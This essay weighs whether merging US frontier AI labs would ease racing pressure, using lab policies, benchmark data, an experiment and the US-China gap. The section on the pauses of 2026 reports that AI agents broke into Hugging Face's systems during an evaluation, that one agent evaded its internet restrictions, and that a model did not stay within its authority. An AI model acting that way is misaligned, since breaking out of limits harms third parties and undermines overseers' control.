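# Would Merging the American Frontier AI Labs End the AI Race or Move It?

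## What is proposed, and what would count as less racing?

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. A handful of American companies qualify, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Since 2023, a senator, a congressional commission and several researchers have floated the idea of one government program to replace or direct these labs' separate efforts. In its full form, this would be a merger, or consolidation, that put the labs' staff, models and compute (the chips, data centers and electricity needed to train and run AI) under one state-directed project, here called the merged project.

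Most of the reasons supporters give for a merger concern espionage and military power. Supporters also argue that separate labs hurry because they fear one another, and that a single lab would have no domestic rival to fear. That argument fails if the merged lab still has to hurry because of China, developers left out of the merger, or competition between its own teams.

### The main proposals

At a Washington AI conference in 2023, Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate intelligence committee, wondered aloud whether merging OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and perhaps Amazon would serve the national security interest. He noted that the country had not had three Manhattan Projects, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb: "we had one". Warner was musing, not introducing a bill, and his later proposals take a different approach. *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive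 AI Agenda* (2026), his office's summary of his 2026 program, lists "promoting competition and safety" as a single priority. Two days later, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) said his Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the idea in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that some kind of government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, with the leading labs "voluntarily" merged (the quotation marks are his) and a core team of a few hundred researchers in a secure location. He guessed that it would be a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud companies and the government, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, rather than literal nationalization.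 He called his main claim descriptive, a forecast of what Washington will do once it takes superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) seriously. He supported it mostly by analogy with the American responses to Covid and to the possibility of an atomic bomb, which were slow and then sudden. But he also argued that the project is the only sane option.

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commissioners define AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. They asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, not a merger, though people often cite the recommendation as a call for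 one. They also asked for a "DX" rating, the top class in a federal system that puts defense orders ahead of commercial ones. In the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist attacked the recommendation on the day it came out as a call for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accepted the goal of American leadership but thought the Manhattan Project was too narrow a template. They preferred the Apollo program, which they describe as a whole-of-society effort.

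None of these statements has less racing as its main purpose. Warner spoke of national security, and the Commission wanted to race. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project might work, starts from espionage and asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Only Aschenbrenner includes competition between labs in the case for a merger, as one consideration among several. A calmer race is therefore mostly a hoped-for side effect of a project with other aims, and those aims bear on whether it would happen.

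### Four degrees of state control

The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* criticizes strategists for switching between labels such as Manhattan and Apollo without a shared vocabulary. A discussion of racing needs separate names for four arrangements, because each affects competition between labs differently.

Under closer state direction, the firms stay separate but the government gains some control over what they do. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how this control could tighten in stages, from mandatory reporting and testing, to government permission for certain training runs and releases, and then to classified development streams and state priority over hardware and power. The firms still compete at every stage, but the state can slow all of them at once.

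With one state customer, the government buys from several labs the way it buys aircraft. The Commission's recommendation is closest to this arrangement. The arrangement may well increase racing, because the firms would compete for the contracts and the Commission wanted the contracts to reward speed.

Pooled compute goes further. The labs keep their names and staff, but a single authority decides who gets the chips for a frontier training run. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes the Defense Production Act as a possible legal route. The act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities and compel companies to accept defense contracts. A president who used it to monopolize the necessary compute would in effect ban frontier training outside the government's project, without nationalizing any company. She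 adds that lawyers disagree about whether this would work in practice, especially without Congress or the courts.

Full merger, at the end of the scale, is the only arrangement that removes the separate labs as decision-makers. Aschenbrenner's joint venture falls somewhere between pooled compute and full merger, depending on details he left for later.

### Where Washington stands

As of early October 2026, the United States has not merged its labs or pooled their compute. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), opens by referring to a race for global technology dominance. McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics that members of the administration compared the mission's scale with both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. But the mission is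 a program for using AI in science, and it does not change the race to build frontier models. The Department of Energy (2025) says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*, the energy secretary is to build a shared computing platform that draws on the national laboratories' supercomputers, and the priority domains are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors.

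The government's direction of AI labs has grown more than any of this suggests. The Cairo Review describes a June 2026 executive order that creates a voluntary 30-day route for labs to give the government access to models before release, with no licensing requirement. It also reports that the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model Anthropic had already judged ready for the public. It concludes that Washington is not close to formal nationalization, but that "soft nationalization" is already happening. In August, Warner and four Senate colleagues complained that officials were improvising this oversight under opaque standards (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

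Some people who do not want a race at all have also called for public ownership. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into public agencies, but only if investors abandon them. Schneier and Sanders argue that public labs could stop "perpetually dueling training runs" and give up the pursuit of AGI. The plan covers only these two labs, so Google, xAI and Meta would carry on outside it.

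Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both outright government ownership and milder forms, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed 50 percent public stake in large AI companies. He argues that government ownership would have officials picking firms and technical approaches, and would end the constant churn through which markets discover what works. He prefers broad taxes or general regulation. From the opposing view, that churn is a good part of what makes labs hurry.

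### What racing pressure is

Racing pressure is the gain a developer expects from moving faster, or the loss it fears from moving slower, because a rival may get there first. This pressure produces an inter-firm race when the rivals are companies and an interstate race when they are governments or national AI sectors.

Racing harms safety mainly by leaving labs less time for it. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes weeks or months, and a lab with a close rival loses customers or position while it waits. It can test less, or release the model before it understands the results. It can also decline to stop when stopping matters most. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), place that moment between human-level and superintelligent AI, when the technology first threatens humanity's survival and safety work is most valuable.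 Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a careful developer would then set risk thresholds that halt development and require a positive argument that the next stage is safe before starting it, but a developer that fears being overtaken will find reasons to skip both.

A lab under pressure also exposes other people to risk. If its haste leads to a catastrophe, most of the damage falls on people who own no part of the lab, while the lab gets the rewards of arriving first. The hazard externality is the part of the risk that falls on others and that the lab therefore ignores.

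The length of delay a developer would accept when something looks wrong is a better measure of racing pressure than its speed. A merged project with all the labs' chips might advance faster than any lab does today and still be under less pressure, because it would be further ahead. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness contains a good test case, in which some safety measurements look ambiguous and the choice is whether to delay the next training run by three months. The reason given for refusing the delay is a report that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead, and the example mentions no American competitor.

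Not all competition is racing pressure in this sense. As Forethought points out, rivals also scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference. A merger would remove the incentives to do these things too.

### A before-and-after test

This suggests a test that compares the total pressure from four sources before and after a merger: the other American labs, foreign states, outsiders, and teams inside a developer. Outsiders include start-ups, labs in allied countries, and makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If pressure disappears between the merged labs and reappears between other parties, the merger has relocated it. A merger reduces racing only if it removes more pressure between labs than it adds elsewhere.

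The answer also depends on what "before" means. The natural baseline is today's labs, but a government strong enough to merge them could presumably regulate them instead, using a common rule that limits the speed of development at every lab. Forethought suggests, for example, requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. The invented figures below show how the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion.

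| Source of pressure | Today's labs | Separate labs under a common rule | Merged project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other American labs | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Foreign states | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Outsiders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Internal teams | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 9 |

With these numbers, the merger moves some of the pressure elsewhere, and it does better than the status quo but worse than regulation. Different numbers could change this ranking. Aschenbrenner would dispute the middle column, since he doubts that regulation could keep up with a crisis where the facts change every week. A common rule that slowed American labs might also raise the figure for foreign states.

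Nobody can measure these quantities in a common unit, and simply adding them together may be wrong. A lab already working at full speed because of one rival cannot speed up much for another. If a developer responds mostly to its nearest competitor, removing that competitor lowers the pressure only to the level set by the next nearest.

Racing between states depends heavily on the lead, the number of months by which a follower trails the most advanced developer. Forethought argues that a larger American lead weakens the incentive to race, since the leader can afford to slow down later. But the leader can have more room to delay than its lead suggests, because some of a follower's progress is diffusion from the leader's ideas, publications, models or stolen secrets. Much of this diffusion stops when the leader stops advancing. Catch-up time, the time a follower needs to reach a leader that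 has stopped advancing, can therefore be longer than the lead.

### Two claims and a verdict

One view holds that most racing is between firms. American labs compete daily for the same customers, investors and researchers. Schneier and Sanders observe that the best models perform similarly and lose their value within months, when a newer one appears. A lab that delays a release by three months to finish testing may therefore lose much of the period in which its model could earn money. Losing to China, by contrast, would harm the country but would not appear in any company's accounts. On this view, a merger would remove the main source of racing. It would also remove a bargaining problem, because separate labs that wanted to give up some of their lead for safety would have to agree to do it together, while a single project could decide alone.

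The opposing view holds that competition with China would dominate whatever happened to the firms. Unlike a company that has lost a quarter, a government that believes a lead of months could decide a war will not expect a chance to recover. A merger would let that government decide how fast to develop AI, in a project it had probably set up to win. China would have reason to respond. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing is likely to see ties between American labs and the state as containment, which pushes both governments to pull their labs closer.

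Both claims can be true, because the first is about where the pressure lies now and the second is largely about where it would lie after a merger. They conflict over whether a merger would raise the pressure between countries more than it would lower the pressure between firms.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude in their Forethought note that it is "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad". They tentatively guess that it would be bad on balance, but because it would concentrate power in one project, so someone who cares only about racing can't rely on that guess. They expect less racing between Western labs, though "maybe not a lot less", because the alternative could be well-regulated labs. They call the effect on the race with China unclear but guess that the race would intensify. Their rough research note lists mechanisms on each side without estimating their size, so the uncertainty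 is about magnitudes, which evidence could in principle narrow. They say it would count against their overall guess if China lacked the compute to respond in kind or if regulation of separate labs was unlikely to work.

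## How hard do American labs race one another?

The leading American labs are close in capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records which model has the highest score at each date. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by the end of June 2026 the top model had changed 17 times. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and no model after GPT-4 stayed there for 100 days. Every top model that Epoch names came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

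Epoch's figures track the leading model rather than the leading company, and OpenAI often displaced its own model, as when o1 replaced o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. Epoch's dates and scores put an OpenAI model on top for most of the period from September 2024 to June 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* therefore goes too far when it presents these figures as a sign of much fiercer competition and says the lead changed hands 17 times.

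Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. According to Epoch, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is roughly two points over a seven-week stay at the top. The uncertainty range around a single model's score is about ten points wide.

| Release date | Model | Lab | Epoch score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
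| Oct 7, 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 | 147.4–157.3 |
| Nov 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.4 | 150.9–160.4 |
| Dec 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 | 152.2–161.4 |
| Feb 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.6 | 152.3–163.1 |
| Feb 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 153.8–164.1 |
| Mar 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 | 155.4–165.5 |
| Apr 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
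| Jun 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |

Anthropic and OpenAI are level for practical purposes. They released their February models on the same day, and in June Claude Fable 5 scored 0.3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which is about a week of progress at the recent rate.

We would expect closely matched labs to race, but short leads don't prove that they do. Labs now release models more often and in smaller steps, which would shorten every lead even if nobody were hurrying. Evidence of pressure has to come from what the labs give up to keep pace.

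### What a lab gains by being ahead

A lab with the best model attracts customers, many of whom can change suppliers fairly easily. Sales, and the prospect of more sales, attract investors, whose money pays for the compute to train the next model. Researchers prefer to work where they can get chips and the most advanced work is happening. Each of these advantages helps produce the others, so a lab that falls behind may worry that it will fall further behind.

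That account is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong the loop is. The Epoch figures count against the strongest version of the account, because OpenAI has led most of the time since late 2024 without pulling away from Google or Anthropic. A lab probably has less to fear from losing first place for a few weeks than from dropping out of the leading group, because it could then no longer charge frontier prices or raise money by promising frontier models.

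A lab can accept some delay if it only has to stay in the leading group, but it could accept none if it had to be first every week. Three months would still be a long delay, almost twice as long as a lab typically stays at the top.

### OpenAI's "code red"

The clearest public case of a rival changing a lab's plans began when Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The model beat ChatGPT on several tests, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025), and Google was also winning users with an image generator. On December 1, thirteen days after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He told them ChatGPT had to improve to avoid falling behind competitors like Google and Anthropic, both American.

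The memo reached the public through leaks. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman asked for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and for delays to other work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) reports that he promised staff faster responses, better reliability and more personalization. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* lists advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse among the postponed work. OpenAI ranks urgency internally from yellow through orange to red, and it had already declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality.

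Within two weeks of a rival's release, OpenAI decided to put off a new source of income to protect its position with users. This is strong evidence that the labs watch and react to one another, but weaker evidence about safety, because the work Altman reportedly postponed was advertising and side products. He also told staff that a new reasoning model, due the following week, already outperformed Gemini. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, so OpenAI must have built most of it before the memo, though the code red may have brought the release forward.

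OpenAI and Google have each declared a "code red" in response to the other's AI products. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, recalls that ChatGPT caused Google's chief executive to declare one three years before Altman did.

### Anthropic ties its pause to its lead

Anthropic's case bears more directly on safety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that under the old version, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic could always revise the policy, so the commitment was never as firm as it sounded.

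Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. In the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful labs would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

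In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Its working threshold for such a model is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The appendix does not put a number on "significant".

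Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic can't yet match them. If a single competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic has made no such promise to delay if several labs are close together and at least one of them is careless. The leading labs are only weeks apart, so Anthropic is more likely to face some version of this case than any other.

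The rewrite removed Anthropic's obligation to pause, but the company clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Anthropic kept the same reasoning about collective action in version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July.

A company that finds a promise hard to keep has an obvious motive to blame its rivals, so Anthropic's own explanation deserves some suspicion. The terms of the new promise are more informative. Anthropic promises to wait for as long as its lead lasts, which comes close to stating in writing how much pressure it is under to race. The policy also doesn't distinguish competitors by nationality, so merging the American labs would not by itself give Anthropic's successor the lead that would require it to wait.

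### A racing game with 338 players

Companies make decisions one at a time and give self-serving explanations for them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked for the same behavior in a game that paired online participants as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

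Each game lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after every further round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied split them. Winners and tied players then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

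The researchers recruited 471 people and analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Their preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a 90 percent maximum as with 60 percent, and their appetite for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent version later. Their test statistics indicate more Unsafe play in that version, by about a third of a standard deviation, but one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

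The findings in the paper's title come from exploratory analysis done after those predictions failed. The clearest pattern is that players imitated each other. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. In the preregistered type of regression, the figure drops to about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

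The evidence that falling behind makes players choose Unsafe is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead (p = 0.048). This result is not significant without a control for the player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations isolates a causal effect.

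The rules also reward a tiny lead far more than any market does. In a nine-round game against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize instead of half, and runs a 10 percent risk of a setback even in the harshest version. That player averages about 99 points, against 59 for playing Safe throughout. Frontier labs swap places every few weeks and the runner-up still earns something, so the game probably exaggerates the temptation to cut corners for a slight advantage.

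In another respect, the game understates the incentive to take risks. Its players bore all the consequences of their risks, whereas some of the harm from a lab's risks falls on people outside the company. Real labs also have regulators, reputations and more than one rival, which the game left out.

The most serious limitation for the question of a merger is that every player had a rival. Unsafe also had the higher payoff in every round whatever the opponent did, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the Unsafe play would disappear without a competitor. The imitation probably does carry over to companies, since Anthropic has written that it will be as careful as its competitors if they are all careful, and it promises much less if they are not.

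### Is leapfrogging a blessing?

Competitors can copy each other's caution as well as their haste. In the experiment, when one player chose Safe, the other became more likely to switch to Safe. Anthropic's promise to match competitors' stronger protections would work the same way if other labs adopted such protections. Forethought adds that a merger would leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice inside the project.

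But labs compete on safety only if customers want safer systems and can recognize them, and customers may not notice what matters most. Search Engine Land reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained that it was colder, less helpful on simple tasks and too cautious. A November update made the model warmer and better at following instructions. Excessive caution in a chatbot differs from protection against a catastrophe, and fixing it may have been right. But the users who disliked the caution had no way to tell whether OpenAI had reduced the risk of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Rivalry is more likely to improve reliability and privacy than to make a lab wait three months over an ambiguous test result.

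The White House has praised the rivalry on other grounds. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, told an antitrust event in March 2026 that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs". He said that one lab's model overtakes another's on some benchmark every week and called that a blessing too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Baasch was arguing that antitrust agencies should be wary of intervening in a market that already has plenty of competition. This is a good argument about prices and the pace of improvement. He was not addressing whether labs that overtake each other so often have time to test their models, and someone mainly concerned about haste would find the same facts worrying.

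### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training more than once in the late summer of 2026 while its rivals kept going, which suggests that competition between firms is not overwhelming. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI responded by pausing some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

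A second stoppage followed in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

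OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second stoppage, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, with access restricted at first. Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, but the labs did not stop together. The result looked much like the situation Anthropic had described as hypothetical in February.

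These decisions rule out the strongest version of the claim that firms race one another. OpenAI gave up training time and a planned release while competitors were level with it or only weeks behind. A model that exceeds its authority could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits or new regulation, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to slow down.

These episodes are less reassuring about whether a lab will wait before something goes wrong. OpenAI paused training only after its agents had escaped their limits, and the Hugging Face attack was already public when it announced the first pause. The shelved release is better evidence, because OpenAI acted on test results. But OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so it had a new flagship to sell while it delayed the successor. A lab without one would have found the same decision harder. It is also too early to know how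 much the delay hurt OpenAI, or how long it will keep the model back if customers start to leave.

On this evidence, American rivals strongly influence when labs release models, what their staff work on and how long a pause they will promise in advance. Their influence on safety itself is harder to see, and the pauses suggest that it has limits. Whether American rivals cause most of the racing depends on how much the labs would hurry if China were their only competitor. Companies that named the competitors they feared named American ones, but a chief executive urging staff to improve a chatbot had little reason to mention China.

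## How much of the race is between the United States and China?

Altman named Google and Anthropic as the rivals to beat in his "code red" memo. Politicians in Washington usually name China, and many talk as if competition with Beijing would set the pace of AI development whatever happened to the American labs. That is true only if Chinese developers are close enough to threaten the American lead and the people with power over the labs treat that threat as a reason to hurry.

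### How far behind are Chinese models?

The newest estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. They still roughly indicate the national gap, because Chinese developers make several of the best open-weight models and the leading American labs keep their best models closed. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points, so open-weight models don't seem to be catching up on this measure.

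Chinese models do seem to be catching up at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Epoch AI compares its 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 Epoch points a year, the gap represents about seven months of progress. But a lag in months can make a follower look closer than it is. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal page by yaroslavvb (2026), counts back to the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one, and that closed model may have scored higher. By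 this count, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind, because it matched GPT-5.4 on a different index. On that index, however, GLM-5.2 scored 51 when Claude Fable 5 already had 60.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers sometimes reach open models through outside hosting services that run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but was far behind the leading American models and failed at the hardest levels.

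Neither the Epoch nor the AISI estimate measures the whole national gap. The comparison is between open-weight and closed models, so it counts American open-weight models on the Chinese side and Chinese closed models on the American side. The tests also cover only models that outsiders can use, and OpenAI, for one, has a model it decided not to release. AISI looked at only one field. A country's position also depends on how many copies of a model it can run and how its companies and armed forces use them, which no test of a single model can measure.

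Some of the closeness also comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), cites Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax carried out "industrial-scale" distillation, with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the accusation. If the claim is right, a Chinese lab can use distillation to stay a few months behind but not to move ahead, because it would then have nobody left to copy.

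The American labs are much closer to one another than to the Chinese labs. China's four-month lag is more than twice the typical seven-week stay at the top, so an American lab that worries mainly about its nearest rival will be concerned with another American lab.

But four to seven months is not a comfortable lead either. A three-month delay over an ambiguous safety test would use up most of a four-month lead if Chinese developers kept moving at the same speed, though they might slow down if they depend on American progress. Even if its American rivals disappeared, a cautious developer would still have a Chinese rival close enough that delaying would seem to give up much of its lead.

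### Chips and export controls

China is probably weaker in compute than in models. The American government controls exports of advanced chips, and the best one Chinese buyers can get with a license is the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending the controls, so "many years" is best taken as a rough guess from an interested party.

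A company that can't import a chip may still be able to rent one abroad. On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to cover overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

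The controls make large training runs harder for Chinese labs and limit how many copies of a finished model they can run. They do much less to stop ideas from spreading. Arbel and Tokson argue that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese labs to use them more efficiently, and that recent progress has depended more on algorithms, where Chinese researchers can innovate. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs would only drive Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. People who want the curbs lifted would say this anyway, but the small number of H200 orders fits their prediction.

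Export controls can therefore both ease and intensify the race. They give American developers more room to wait by lengthening the American lead, but they also give Beijing a reason to treat AI as a national struggle. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rules, shortly before China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end.

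### What Beijing and the Chinese labs want

Whether the Chinese government seeks general AI or superintelligence is a separate question from whether Chinese companies do, and there is little public evidence about the government. Xi Jinping said in September that China and the United States may compete on AI but "may cooperate even more", and that AI must stay under human control, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). A ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, later called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

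None of these statements sets general AI or superintelligence as a national aim. But they are weak evidence that no such aim exists, because a government that hoped to develop either first would have good reason to sound cooperative in public and would welcome talks that might slow the leader down.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), specialists in international relations and AI, draw a similar conclusion more carefully. They write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The "yet" matters because they want Washington to avoid provoking a race that has not fully started. They think such a race could end in defeat by a rival, war, or humans losing control of AI.

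China does compete over military uses of AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said the Chinese army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An army can want faster decisions from today's models even if its government has no plan to build superintelligence. American officials could easily mistake that for a plan to build it, and would have little reason to wait for proof.

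Chinese companies' behavior shows that they want to stay near the frontier. DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, four months after OpenAI released o1, OpenAI's first such model. It is unclear from this whether the companies want to build superintelligence or a cheap substitute for American products. The difference may not matter much to an American lab worried about its lead, because the models would look the same for some time.

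The Chinese companies also compete with one another. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the developer of GLM-5.2 all offer open-weight models, so users can switch between them about as easily as between American chatbots. Kimi K3, for example, beat GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, on hacking tasks. This domestic rivalry probably accounts for some of the pace of Chinese AI development, though it is hard to say how much. The model releases that some Americans see as moves in a national campaign may be the result of competition between Chinese firms, which a merger of American labs would not end.

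### Washington behaves as if China were racing

American officials' own statements lack this ambiguity. Trump's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", makes "dominance in this global race" its primary goal and calls for fewer regulatory barriers. Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere, so the concern is bipartisan.

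Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has come closest to explicitly trading safety for speed. When he ordered the integration of AI into military systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals don't quite match those of its users. He was talking about using AI in the armed forces, not training the next frontier model. Still, he has already accepted the kind of reasoning that would lead a state project to refuse a three-month delay.

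The US government's actions are less consistent than its speeches. A government convinced that a few months' lead could decide a war would hardly let Nvidia sell its second-tier chip to China. It would probably also have imposed strict security on the labs by now. Officials seem to believe in the race enough to resist slowing down, without being willing to do everything that winning would require.

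The industry uses the same belief. When Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, the head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China", and advertisements for the moratorium warned against letting China get "the upper hand". A lobbyist argued that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country down. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has praised "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

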